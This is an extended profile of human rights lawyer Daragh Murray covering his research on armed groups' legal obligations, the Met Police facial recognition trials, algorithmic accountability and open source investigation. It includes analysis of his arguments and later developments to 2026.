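# Daragh Murray: career and work in human rights law, from Essex to Queen Mary University of London

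## Education, human rights work in Gaza, and research on armed groups

Daragh Murray is Reader in International Law and Human Rights at Queen Mary University of London. He works on how human rights law applies to armed conflict, policing, surveillance and artificial intelligence (AI). His first subject was non-state armed groups, which are organised groups that use force and are not part of a state, such as rebel movements. International law developed as law between states, and it has always been hard to say what these groups owe to the people they rule. Murray tried to answer that question in his first book, published in 2016. He trained as a computer scientist before turning to law, and his work has since moved back towards computing, through a project on big data at the University of Essex and now through his research at Queen Mary.

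### From computer science to Gaza and Libya

Queen Mary University of London's staff profile, *Daragh Murray*, lists four degrees: a BA in computer science from Trinity College Dublin, an MSc in computer security and forensics from Dublin City University, an LLM (a master's degree in law) from the Irish Centre for Human Rights, and a PhD in law from Essex. In the university's interview, *A conversation with Daragh Murray*, he calls this "a bit of a complicated academic background". The oldest article on his publication list, from 2009, connects computing and law, dealing with freedom of expression on the internet under Britain's counter-terrorism law.

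Murray held a Government of Ireland research scholarship. He also worked in the Gaza Strip for the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, where he headed the International Unit, according to his author profile on The Conversation from his Essex years. In a 2012 book chapter, he commented on the UN committee that monitored the follow-up to the Goldstone report, the report of the UN inquiry into the Gaza war of 2008–09.

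In November 2011, a few weeks after the war in Libya ended, Murray went there as rapporteur of a fact-finding mission, responsible for its report. The Arab Organization for Human Rights had set up the mission with the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, and the International Legal Assistance Consortium joined them. The mission began work on 17 November (Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, *Independent Civil Society Mission to Libya Begins*, 2011) and finished on 23 November (Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, *Independent Civil Society Mission to Libya Concludes*, 2011). Its members looked into the conduct of Muammar Gaddafi's government, the rebels who overthrew him, and NATO. They went to Tripoli, Misrata, Sirte and several other towns, visited places of detention, and interviewed witnesses, victims and fighters.

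The Independent Civil Society Fact-Finding Mission to Libya published its report in January 2012. Its chapter on the rebels covers possible torture in detention centres at Sibrata and Zawiya, the killing of people who were no longer fighting, and the forced displacement of people from Tawergha. The mission had planned to visit Benghazi, which the opposition had held longest, but it conducted no interviews east of Sirte, and its members warned that conditions around Benghazi might be different. This limits what the report can show about how rebels govern. Still, Murray had now seen people who had been held in rebel as well as government detention, and the report's legal chapter describes in a couple of sentences the problem that his book would address.

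By the time he was finishing that book, he was a lecturer at Essex Law School and director of the Human Rights Centre Clinic there.

### Human rights law, humanitarian law and the three-part test

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect the rights of people under their authority. It applies in both peace and war. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies only once an armed conflict exists, but then it binds every party, including rebels.

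Different legal rules apply once an armed conflict exists. The *Beyond Compliance Symposium* (2025), a series on the specialist blog Armed Groups and International Law, lists some of the changes: the rules on force shift from those for policing to those for battle, some crimes become war crimes, and humanitarian bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) may offer their services to all sides. Lawyers call fighting between a state and a rebel group, or between two such groups, a non-international armed conflict. To identify one, the Libya mission used the test laid down by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which excludes riots and requires that the violence be intense and protracted enough and that the groups be organised enough.

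On this analysis, human rights law alone governed the shooting of demonstrators in Libya from 15 February 2011. The situation became a non-international armed conflict around 10 March, after some 18 days of armed hostilities, when heavy weapons were in use and the rebels had a council and military command. Humanitarian law then applied as well. A separate international conflict started alongside the first on 19 March, when foreign air forces began to strike Libyan targets.

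The mission noted that a rebel movement that becomes the government is responsible under international law for its conduct since the start of its insurgency. But it treated what the rebels did before taking power as mainly a matter of humanitarian law, not of direct human rights obligations. Prisoners held by Gaddafi's government could therefore invoke both bodies of law, while those held by the rebels could mainly invoke only humanitarian law. If the fighting had never reached the level of an armed conflict, the rebels' prisoners might have had neither.

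States face the opposite difficulty, because both bodies of law apply to them in wartime and somebody has to work out which rule governs which act. Murray's other 2016 book, the *Practitioners’ Guide to Human Rights Law in Armed Conflict*, published for the London policy institute Chatham House, is a manual on this problem. He wrote it with five consultant authors after expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to the University of Essex's *Research Case Study*. Elizabeth Wilmshurst of Chatham House chaired the meetings. The group, as listed in the guide, included Françoise Hampson, Dapo Akande, Charles Garraway, Noam Lubell and Michael Meyer of the British Red Cross. The guide covers the conduct of hostilities, detention, humanitarian assistance, cyber operations and investigations. Its intended readers include military lawyers, officials and judges.

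The distinction in human rights law between absolute rights and rights that can be limited matters for the rest of Murray's career. The right not to be tortured is absolute, so states can never justify torture. Others, such as the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, can be limited if the interference passes the three-part test under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state must act "in accordance with the law" and for a legitimate aim, and the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society". For example, police who want to tap a telephone need a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how officers may use the power, and an aim that the Convention accepts, such as preventing crime. The tap must also answer a pressing need and go no further than that need requires. Disputes are usually about this third requirement.

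### The argument of the 2016 book

In a 2015 article, Murray asked how humanitarian law treaties come to bind armed groups that never signed them. He accepted the theory of legislative jurisdiction, which holds that a state can, by ratifying a treaty, create obligations for everyone in its territory, including armed groups. He also saw that the same principle might one day bind these groups to other law, such as human rights law.

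Murray's *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Armed Groups* (2016) tries to find a legal basis for giving such groups human rights duties and to explain how those duties would work in practice. Essex, which submitted the book to Britain's 2021 research assessment, argued that neither task would have fitted into an article.

Human rights law presupposes that one party has power over another. A state can imprison, tax or silence people, and so it owes them certain things. Lawyers call this relationship vertical. If a rebel group drives the police and judges out of a province and replaces them with its own men, the people there still live under an authority. Murray treats the group as a "vertical authority" in the state's place, so the relationship remains vertical, with a new party at the top. For him, the group must exist independently of the state, which it shows by displacing the state's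 authority. He does not make the much broader claim that private persons in general owe each other human rights duties.

The argument so far shows why such duties would make sense, but not that they exist in law. Murray himself says that the main human rights treaties address states. He argues in two steps that the duties nonetheless have a legal basis.

The first is the de facto control theory, the view that a body that displaces a state's authority over people can come under international law because of that control. He pairs it with the "implied mandate", an old principle that courts should recognise certain acts of an unlawful or unrecognised authority, such as registering a marriage, for the sake of the population.

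Murray's second step is to interpret the treaties in light of present-day law. The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that interpretation "cannot remain unaffected by the subsequent development of law". Murray argues that when states drafted the human rights treaties, lawyers accepted only tentatively that international law could bind anyone but a state. They now accept it far more readily, and human rights have become central to the legal order. On this reading, a treaty can apply to a group that has taken the state's place.

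The first step seems the weaker of the two, so much of the argument depends on the second. The implied mandate is usually used to treat a de facto authority's acts as valid, but Murray needs it to support duties. Someone can accept that a couple married under such a regime are legally married and still doubt that the regime has taken on a duty to respect the right to a fair trial.

Human rights lawyers commonly divide a state's duties into respecting a right by not violating it, protecting it against violation by others, and fulfilling it by providing the institutions and services it requires. Murray uses this "respect, protect, fulfil" framework to divide duties between the state and an armed group. The state remains the original bearer of all of them. The group takes on only those that match the authority it has displaced, and only while the displacement lasts. If a group runs the only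 prison in a valley while the government still pays the teachers, then on this logic the group is responsible for what happens in the prison and the government for the schools. Murray calls this arrangement "necessary but not ideal".

### The strike in Colombia

His best example is the Urabeños, an armed group in Colombia. In 2012, after their leader was killed, they called a "strike" and effectively shut down business and public transport in six of the country's 32 provinces. A year later, the Office of the Prosecutor at the International Criminal Court concluded that the group was not party to a non-international armed conflict.

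The prosecutor applied the two requirements for an armed conflict, which are organised parties and sufficiently intense fighting. The Urabeños were organised enough, but their fighting with the Colombian state was not intense enough. Their fighting with a rival group, the Rastrojos, met the intensity requirement, but the Rastrojos were not organised enough. Humanitarian law therefore did not bind the Urabeños. On the traditional view, human rights law did not bind them either, even though they could close nearly a fifth of the country's provinces.

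The example shows clearly that the existence of an armed conflict is a poor measure of a group's power over people. It is weaker evidence that this group had replaced the state, since a group can stop the buses for a while without being able to govern, and Murray himself sets a high threshold for finding that a group has displaced the state outside armed conflict. He uses the case only to argue that such groups should not automatically fall outside human rights law. He makes the same point with Boko Haram, which held significant control over parts of northern Nigeria before 2013, when arguably no armed conflict existed there, and with groups that keep control of an area after the fighting dies down.

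### Objections and replies

*EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, hosted a discussion of the book with the lawyers Jonathan Horowitz, Cordula Droege of the ICRC and Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva. Murray responded to their points in his *Author’s Response* on the blog.

Horowitz raised the issue of state sovereignty. Governments fear that giving rebels duties under international law also gives them standing and makes the government look illegitimate or weak. They had the same fear in 1949, when they negotiated common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, the first treaty rule for internal wars. Murray answers that the group's existence, rather than its legal duties, limits the state's authority. The duties only respond to a loss that has already happened, and they lapse when the state returns. He cites the European Court of Human Rights, which dealt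 with the de facto authority in northern Cyprus without accepting that doing so made the authority legitimate or reduced Cyprus's sovereignty. The argument is legally convincing, but it might not reassure a government in the middle of a rebellion, because such a government fears how rebels will use the recognition, and the court's reasoning does not prevent that.

Droege and Sassòli both pressed Murray on the legal basis, since the human rights treaties bind states. Sassòli added that armed groups controlled territory long before states adopted these treaties, so the drafters could have included them and did not. Murray accepts this history and relies on how the law has changed since. This is consistent, but his case then depends heavily on how far a later reader may go in reinterpreting the treaties, because he uses evolutionary interpretation to add a new kind of duty-bearer, which goes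 further than updating the meaning of a word.

Murray reports Sassòli's suggestion that it might be safer to limit human rights duties to groups that are party to an armed conflict, since they already have duties under humanitarian law and therefore some legal personality to which further duties can attach. Murray uses the example of the Urabeños to argue against this limit. If groups have these duties because they displace the state's authority, the duties cannot depend on whether there is an armed conflict. He does agree with Sassòli that the duties should vary with the group and the context, so a group outside a conflict would never face the full list.

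Droege and Horowitz shared a practical worry about whether armed groups would be willing and able to comply with human rights law. On willingness, Murray points out that many groups govern in some way, often early on, and have reasons to govern tolerably well. A group that lives off the drug trade benefits from a population that gives it no trouble. A group like the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla movement, also wanted people to accept that it represented them. Human rights law largely concerns how to govern with the population's interests in mind, and it leaves room for security needs, so he thinks outsiders can present it to such groups as guidance as well as prohibition.

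Murray said less about whether armed groups are able to meet their obligations. He wrote that the content of these duties should take account of what armed groups do and why, and that working it out was the necessary next step. Until the duties are specified, nobody can say whether a group of a few hundred fighters could meet them. He returned to the question in a 2018 article in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, on building the practice, motivation and ideology of armed groups into the rules to promote compliance.

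The criterion of independence is hard to apply because many armed groups rely on a foreign patron for money and weapons. If a group must exist independently before it has any obligations, someone has to decide how much outside support it can receive and still count as independent.

### Can rebels lawfully detain people?

Murray had been working on a narrower version of the same problem for some time. He asked in the title of a post on EJIL: Talk! whether humanitarian law gives armed groups legal authority to set up courts. The post was prompted by *Serdar Mohammed*, an English case about a man whom British forces had held in Afghanistan. The case set off a long argument over whether humanitarian law authorises any detention in internal wars. The treaties regulate how captors must treat detainees in such wars but do not expressly grant a power to detain.

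In a 2017 article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, Murray concluded that humanitarian law must implicitly give armed groups a legal basis for detention. International law prohibits arbitrary detention, which includes detention without a legal basis. A state can create that basis by statute, but on the usual view an armed group cannot. Unless humanitarian law provides one, every detention by an armed group is unlawful from the start, and the rules on how to detain properly have no lawful detention to regulate.

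Kevin Jon Heller disagreed in *IHL Does Not Authorise Detention in NIAC* (Opinio Juris, 2017), arguing that international humanitarian law (IHL) can regulate detention by armed groups in non-international armed conflicts (NIACs) without authorising it. Murray replied less than two weeks later in *Examining Detention Authority in NIAC* (2017), stressing that detention is a core activity in armed conflict and central to military operations.

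Heller seems right about the logic, since humanitarian law regulates how rebels fight and nobody takes it to authorise rebellion. Murray's position is stronger as a point about incentives, because a commander who learns that he can never lawfully hold captured soldiers has little reason to study the rules on how to treat them. That is a reason to want the law to authorise detention, but it does not show that the law already does.

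### Where the debate stands

Other scholars have reached conclusions close to Murray's by different routes. Katharine Fortin started from the contradiction that UN commissions of inquiry and special rapporteurs quite commonly hold armed groups to human rights standards even though the law is in dispute, as she observes in *The Accountability of Armed Groups under Human Rights Law*. According to a note on her 2017 book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the groups' duties come from customary law, but it is still an open question which human rights obligations they can and should bear.

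Tilman Rodenhäuser dropped the vertical relationship on which Murray's theory rests. In the conclusion to Part II of his book on armed groups, he argued that human rights can also apply between private actors, and that where a state loses control of territory, the law should assign duties directly to the group according to its nature and capacity. In a blog discussion of the book, Murray asked whether a group really needs a different kind of organisation to have human rights duties than to be party to a conflict. Rodenhäuser replied in Opinio Juris' *Organizing Rebellion Symposium* (2019) that he did not claim that all armed groups have such duties "(yet) as a matter of law".

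Agreement is strongest about groups that control territory. In *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Armed Groups*, Wiesener and Jean-Marie Henckaerts review the practice of international bodies and conclude that human rights law binds armed groups at least when they control territory and can exercise government-like functions there. Henckaerts co-wrote the ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law, so this is not a fringe view. It would cover a rebel government with courts and prisons, but not obviously the Urabeños, who could close down a province without administering it. Murray's claim goes further than the settled law for groups of that kind.

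UN human rights experts have sought commitments from armed groups without waiting for the legal theory to be settled. In the *Joint Statement HR Responsibilities ANSA* (2021), they called on armed non-state actors (ANSA) to "expressly commit" to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. The statement uses the word "responsibilities", a weaker term than "obligations", and the request for a commitment suggests that the duty is disputed. In November 2025, contributors to the symposium at Armed Groups and International Law were still working on the situations that had troubled Murray in Colombia and Nigeria, which were "not legally an armed conflict, but hard to describe as 'peace'".

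## The Essex big data project and the work with Lorna McGregor and Pete Fussey

Murray had been at Essex for six months when the university's Human Rights Centre began the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project (HRBDT) in October 2015. Its researchers asked whether existing human rights law could deal with big data and AI or would have to change, which was much the same question Murray had asked about rebel groups.

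The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science in Britain, gave the project about £5 million, and Essex added £1 million. Cambridge and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights were partners. The project ended in March 2022, according to the University of Essex's *Human Rights, Big Data and Technology*, but the grant entry in the university's *Operationalising Human Rights Standards in the Governance of State and Business Use*, a case study for the 2021 research assessment, runs only to September 2021.

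Lorna McGregor, a professor of law at Essex, was the first-named holder of the grant. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, was deputy director of the project, and Murray was deputy director of one of its workstreams. Murray worked with McGregor and Fussey on regulation and surveillance. The team also studied health and humanitarian aid.

### Human rights law for algorithms

In April 2019 McGregor, Murray and Vivian Ng published an article on algorithmic accountability in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*. Governments and companies were then writing AI strategies full of general principles, usually labelled as ethics or "responsible" AI. According to the University of Essex's account of the research, such principles give people who use AI too little guidance on how to meet their existing human rights obligations. A bank can promise that its lending software will be fair without saying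 what would count as unfair, who will check, or what customers can do if they are wrongly refused a loan. Human rights law at least starts with an agreed list of rights, tests for deciding when someone has violated them, and a duty to provide a remedy.

The article rules out using any algorithm that has a discriminatory aim or effect, and using one where the safeguards are too weak to prevent harm to human rights or to remedy it afterwards. The second ban depends on the setting, so the same software could be lawful in an agency with proper oversight and unlawful in one without it. The rule is demanding because, in effect, the agency must have its safeguards ready before it starts using the algorithm.

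For everything else, McGregor, Murray and Ng propose measures for prevention, oversight and remedy, from the first idea for a system through its design to its daily use. An organisation would carry out regular human rights impact assessments, monitor itself, report to outsiders and give people a way to complain.

McGregor and colleagues drew on this framework, for example, in evidence they sent to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights about a contact-tracing app. The British health service was developing the app in May 2020 to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19.

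At the planning stage, the government would have to show that the app could work. McGregor and colleagues warned that it would be less effective if few people used it. This affects whether the app is necessary, because an app with few users still collects their data but prevents few infections. They also raised "digital exclusion", where some people are left without the app's protection, and "mission creep", where officials later use the data for something else. Designers can address both before the app is built, for instance by collecting less data and deleting it sooner.

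McGregor and colleagues wanted the app to have a dedicated legal basis and an independent oversight body while it was in use. The body could check whether officials were using the data only for tracing. Remedies would also matter. For example, a cleaner who lost a week's wages because the app wrongly told her to stay at home would need somewhere to complain and someone with the power to correct the mistake.

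The framework suits a health service or a police force better than a company. Companies acquire human rights duties mostly through the laws that states pass, and Murray's argument about armed groups is hard to extend to a bank because a bank has not displaced the state. Even so, the United Nations Secretary-General cited the article in 2020 as authority for using human rights law to guide responses to new technology.

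In a 2019 article in the *Israel Law Review*, Murray and Fussey combined legal and sociological analysis to argue for rethinking how human rights law treats states' bulk monitoring of communications data, which records who contacted whom and when. In 2021 they wrote about who should oversee this monitoring. HRBDT also held four workshops with the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. The office later told Essex that the workshops had influenced how it evaluates necessity.

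### Watching the Metropolitan Police trials

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. London's Metropolitan Police tested it in ten live operations between 2016 and 2019, starting at the Notting Hill Carnival. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) examines the last six. Two were at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, two in Soho and two in Romford.

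Fussey watched all six from beginning to end. He spent most of the time in the control room, where officers decided what to do about each match, and he went to the briefings and debriefings. Murray led the legal analysis, which covered every document the Met provided. They also interviewed police officers, regulators and the civil liberties groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch. The Met had told the public that the Biometrics Commissioner was one of three authorities regulating its use of the technology, but the Commissioner's office told the researchers that this was outside its remit.

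The system produced 46 matches. Three came before the officers assigned to stop people were in position, and one was a repeat match of the same person, which left 42 to analyse. Officers compared the images and rejected 16 matches as not credible. They tried to stop the people in the other 26 and lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system was wrong about 14 and right about eight.

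The eight correct matches are 36% of the 22 completed stops and 19% of all 42 matches. The second percentage is lower because it includes 20 matches that could not be counted as correct, since nobody established who the people were. Officers rejected 16 of these matches and lost the people in the other four.

Fussey and Murray therefore wrote that the matches were *verifiably* correct on eight occasions, which leaves open how many others were correct. If all 20 unchecked matches had been correct, the figure would have been 28 out of 42, or 67%. That is very unlikely, since some mismatches, such as a large difference in age, are obvious. But the "81 per cent inaccurate" in Tony Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), a report in the trade magazine *Police Professional*, was still a misreading, because it counts every unchecked match as an error.

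The Met preferred to divide its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. If 10,000 people walk past a camera and the system flags 12 of them, ten wrongly, the error rate per face is 0.1%, but five out of six matches are wrong. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the error rate per match, because the rate per face only measures a passer-by's chance of being flagged by mistake. In their 2020 chapter *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Fussey and Murray objected that dividing by all faces plays down what happens to the people the system flags.

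Twenty-two completed stops are too few for either 19% or 36% to be a precise measure of the software's accuracy. The trials provide better evidence about the officers, who had looked at the images in all 22 cases, judged the match credible, and been wrong in 14. Fussey and Murray called this a "presumption to intervene". Whenever the control room radioed out a description while its officers were still deciding, the officers on the street tried to stop the person. At the second Romford trial, officers on the street had handheld devices that showed them the matches. They never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, but they often overruled a decision not to.

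### The legal findings and the police reply

The Met's aims of preventing crime and finding wanted people were legitimate enough, but Murray and Fussey doubted that the force met the other two parts of the three-part test.

No statute expressly authorised live facial recognition. The Met listed six sources of law, but Murray and Fussey thought that only two, the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, could even implicitly authorise it. The common law gives the police broad powers to prevent crime and keep order, but it does not specify who may go on a watchlist or where the cameras may point. The Met could have filled some of this gap with public guidance, but it carried out five of the ten deployments before it put any detailed information online, so a Londoner in 2017 had little chance of foreseeing how the police would use the technology.

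On necessity, the researchers found no document in which the Met had properly weighed the alternatives or justified the interference with people's rights. People listed as "wanted" could be wanted by a court or only for questioning, for a wide range of offences. Some records were out of date, so the system flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences that probably would not have put them on the list.

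People could in theory avoid the cameras, but at some sites this meant an 18-minute detour, and police could treat avoidance as suspicious. The Met was running a research trial and a police operation at the same time, so someone who declined to take part in the research could become a suspect in the operation.

Fussey and Murray concluded that it was "highly possible" that a court would hold the trials unlawful. They drew no conclusion about police use of the technology in general.

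The Met had received a draft but chose not to use its right of reply. After publication, Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner at the Met, criticised the report's "negative and unbalanced tone". He called the pilot a success and said the public would expect the police to try new methods. His point about the purpose of a trial was fair, but it does not refute the finding about the legal basis, because a trial on a public street interferes with the same rights as any other operation.

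Thompson said the Met had commissioned the study. Fussey and Murray wrote in the report that it was independent and funded by the ESRC, and in their 2020 chapter that the Met had "invited" them. So the Met gave them access but did not pay for the work.

### The Commissioner's guidance and the *Bridges* case

The best evidence that the report influenced policy comes from a case study that Essex itself submitted for assessment, so it calls for some caution. The university claims that the research informed two sets of national guidance by the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, from 2019 and 2020. The 2019 guidance came out in March, four months before the report, and Fussey and Murray cite it in the report, so any influence on it must have come from research still in progress. The claim about the 2020 guidance is stronger, because the Commissioner wrote to Essex that the work had had "a significant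 influence" on it and named four sections that showed this influence.

Essex also claims influence on *Bridges*, the first court case about police use of live facial recognition. Liberty brought the case for Ed Bridges, who believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at a peaceful protest against the arms trade and again while he was Christmas shopping. In September 2019 the High Court ruled that common law powers were "amply sufficient" and that the technology was no more intrusive than ordinary CCTV. Fussey and Murray found that comparison hard to reconcile with the court's finding that the cameras engaged the privacy rights of everyone who passed them.

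Bridges won his appeal in 2020. According to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, the Court of Appeal found too few constraints on where police could use the technology and whom they could put on watchlists. Essex says that its research shaped several of Liberty's arguments, and that HRBDT also contributed to a submission to the court at the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's invitation. It also says that the ruling reflects the report on both the legal basis and necessity. The claim about the legal basis is easier to accept, because the court found that police had too much discretion, which was one of the report's main criticisms.

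The police could fix that fault by writing a better policy. Murray and Fussey had wanted explicit authorisation in law, but the ruling did not require Parliament to provide it.

### Live facial recognition in late 2026

Murray and Fussey published a book, *Facial Recognition Surveillance*, with Oxford University Press in July 2025 (Queen Mary University of London, *Publications*). By then, London police routinely used the technology. In the year to September 2025, deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025). The force scanned more than three million faces and reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% (BBC, *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*).

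That is more than 300 times lower than the rate the Met gave for the trials. The system now also does well on the measure that Fussey and Murray preferred. A rate of 0.0003% of three million faces is about ten false alerts. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, about one alert in a hundred was false. In the trials, identity checks found 14 errors in 22 stops. The comparison is rough, and the police did the recent counting themselves, but neither problem could explain such a large gap. The accuracy figures from 2019 describe an early system and don't show how accurate the present one is.

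Eight out of ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met answered that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. That is fair, but such a small sample also cannot show that the system is unbiased. Fussey and Murray had made this point in 2020, when the Met was claiming that ethnicity made no significant difference, based on the 28 people its officers had engaged in the trials.

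Officers can still handle a rare false alert badly. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother near London Bridge. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints.

Results vary from place to place. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned over 470,000 passers-by in a six-month pilot that led to 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The government also credits the pilot with a 10.5% fall in local crime, but this is weak evidence without a similar area for comparison. A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results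 from rail trial*, 2026).

Police are still expanding their use of live facial recognition. The Met planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street for December 2026, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter on surveillance. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, with equipment from South Wales. McConvey reported in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026) that immigration officers also have rules for using it.

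The courts have so far accepted the police's response to *Bridges*. In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge by Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, to the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024 (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026). The policy permits deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present, and it sets detailed criteria for watchlists. The judges held that these limits met the "in accordance with the law" requirement and that the faults identified in *Bridges* no longer arose.

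The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not rule on whether the results justify scanning so many people. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The case did not settle Murray and Fussey's doubts about necessity.

The government has moved towards the explicit law Murray and Fussey called for in 2019. Ministers promised a specific law requiring police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. They also promised a statutory code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Murray and Fussey had complained in 2020 that no regulator had the authority to limit deployments.

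William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but noted that practice still differed between forces. He was waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament, and he found some details missing, including how the law would measure necessity and proportionality.

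## Open source investigation and the book Digital Witness

Murray studied state surveillance with Fussey, and from 2016 he also taught students to use publicly available material to check what states had done. This method, called open source investigation, uses material such as online videos, photographs and satellite images to research possible abuses. Murray founded a student unit at Essex that did this work, and he co-edited the first textbook on it. His later research on the subject is largely about gaps in the method.

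### How investigators check a video

In *Mapping the Use of Open Source Research in UN Human Rights Investigations*, Murray, McDermott and Koenig (2022) quote a former social media analyst who came across a video of a protester who had been shot. The analyst then found a live stream that showed the whole sequence of events.

An investigator with a clip like this starts by looking for more footage of the same event. In *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, Alexa Koenig lists Boolean searches among the usual methods. These combine or exclude search terms, so the investigator can search for the name of a square and the local word for "shooting" while leaving out an older protest there. The investigator saves a copy of any footage found, because the uploader or the platform may delete it. The investigator also records the web address and the time,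 and usually computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Otherwise a defence lawyer can argue that the video in court is not the one that was online.

The investigator then checks where the clip came from. A reverse image search finds earlier copies of a picture, which can show that the footage is older than the event or from another country. Victims' groups sometimes pass such footage to UN investigators in good faith. The search is less useful against a new fake. In 2014, for example, several leading news organisations reported on a video that appeared to show a Syrian boy rescuing a girl from gunfire, but Norwegian film-makers had filmed it in Malta.

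The investigator establishes the place by comparing buildings, roads and hills in the video with satellite images. Once she knows the place and the date, she can work out the time from the length and direction of shadows. The time stamps on the live stream of the protester made this step easy. She also looks into who filmed the video, from where, and what else that person has posted.

The live stream showed that the man never threatened the soldiers. A lawyer most needs to know this because the legality of lethal force depends on whether there was an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A clip that began with the shot would not have shown whether he had threatened them.

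Many videos leave such questions open. People filming the aftermath of an artillery strike usually focus on the dead and injured, while an investigator trying to work out who fired would prefer a close-up of the shell fragments.

Investigators can use a verified video as a lead to witnesses, as support for what witnesses say, or as direct evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over killings that appeared in videos on social media. The University of Essex's *Digital Verification Unit* page describes the warrant as based "entirely" on open source information, but Murray and his co-authors say "primarily", which is a safer description. A warrant requires much less proof than a conviction.

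### The Digital Verification Unit and Raqqa

Murray set up the Digital Verification Unit at Essex's Human Rights Centre in 2016, with Amnesty International as its main partner. Amnesty was building a network of student volunteers, the Digital Verification Corps, to help its researchers check social media material. Essex was a founding member. In its early days the Corps had 70 students at Essex, Berkeley, Pretoria and Toronto, according to The Engine Room's *Amnesty International's Digital Verification Corps*. Cambridge and Hong Kong had joined by the end of 2019.

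Students from any department could apply to the Essex unit, which trained them at the start of each academic year. Murray told the United Nations that online footage let investigators work in depth from a distance "really for the first time". He thought universities were well placed to do this work because they had keen students and a research environment where the skills could develop.

The Corps' best-known work concerned Raqqa, the Syrian city that a US-led coalition bombed in 2017 to drive out Islamic State. Students searched for videos and photographs of the city and located the destroyed buildings on Google Earth. Another group of volunteers then compared satellite images from different dates to narrow down when each building had been destroyed.

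Amnesty's investigators in Raqqa used these results to find survivors and witnesses. According to Amnesty International's *Open source investigation on Raqqa, Syria wins best 'international collaboration'* (2019), the work fed into an investigation by Amnesty and the monitoring group Airwars, published in April 2019. The investigation credibly identified more than 1,600 victims. This figure came from the investigation as a whole, because students could date a building's collapse but other evidence was needed to establish who had been inside.

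In November 2019 the project won the Times Higher Education award for International Collaboration of the Year, shared by the Corps, Essex and the other partner universities. The local Gazette quoted the judges' praise for "data-driven evidence that can be used to prosecute war crimes". In practice, the work on Raqqa mainly helped Amnesty challenge official accounts of the bombing.

In 2019 the Unit also investigated the effects of the Cerro de Pasco mine in Peru with the Center for Climate Crime Analysis. According to Essex, this helped the Center get invited to report to the ethics council of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The fund announced in 2020 that it would sell its shares in Glencore, the mine's owner, but Essex does not show that the report was the reason. In 2022 the Unit gave the West African regional court an expert brief verifying videos of violence against protesters at the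 Lekki toll gate in Nigeria.

The Unit continued after Murray left for Queen Mary. By early 2024 three other academics were running it with 25 students, according to the University of Essex (2024), and Sabina Garahan is now its director. Its students contributed this year to Amnesty's report on the crackdown on protesters in Iran. Amnesty International's *Digital Investigations Summit 2026*, the invitation to a tenth-anniversary meeting of the Corps planned for Geneva in October, lists seven member institutions, including only two of the four early members, Essex and Berkeley.

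### *Digital Witness*

Murray edited *Digital Witness* with Koenig and Sam Dubberley. Koenig ran the Human Rights Center at Berkeley and later became a mentor on Murray's fellowship. Dubberley was a former broadcast journalist who worked for Amnesty and was a consultant to HRBDT. Oxford University Press published the book in January 2020, and Amnesty hosted the launch in London on 26 February. According to Amnesty International's *Groundbreaking textbook on open source human rights investigations launches*, the editors wanted every human rights organisation to consider using open source information for campaigning or legal cases.

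The book has 15 chapters in four sections. It opens with the history and theory of open source investigation, then explains how to find, preserve and verify material and how to read satellite images. The third section covers ethics and safety, including the trauma investigators can suffer from watching violent footage. The last two chapters discuss how to combine open source material with other evidence and make it useful in legal proceedings.

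Murray wrote the opening chapter with Christoph Koettl and Dubberley. It traces the use of open source investigation in human rights reporting, sorting developments into categories and illustrating them with cases. The history covers smartphones and social media as well as satellite images of prison camps in North Korea and ethnic cleansing in Darfur, places investigators could not visit.

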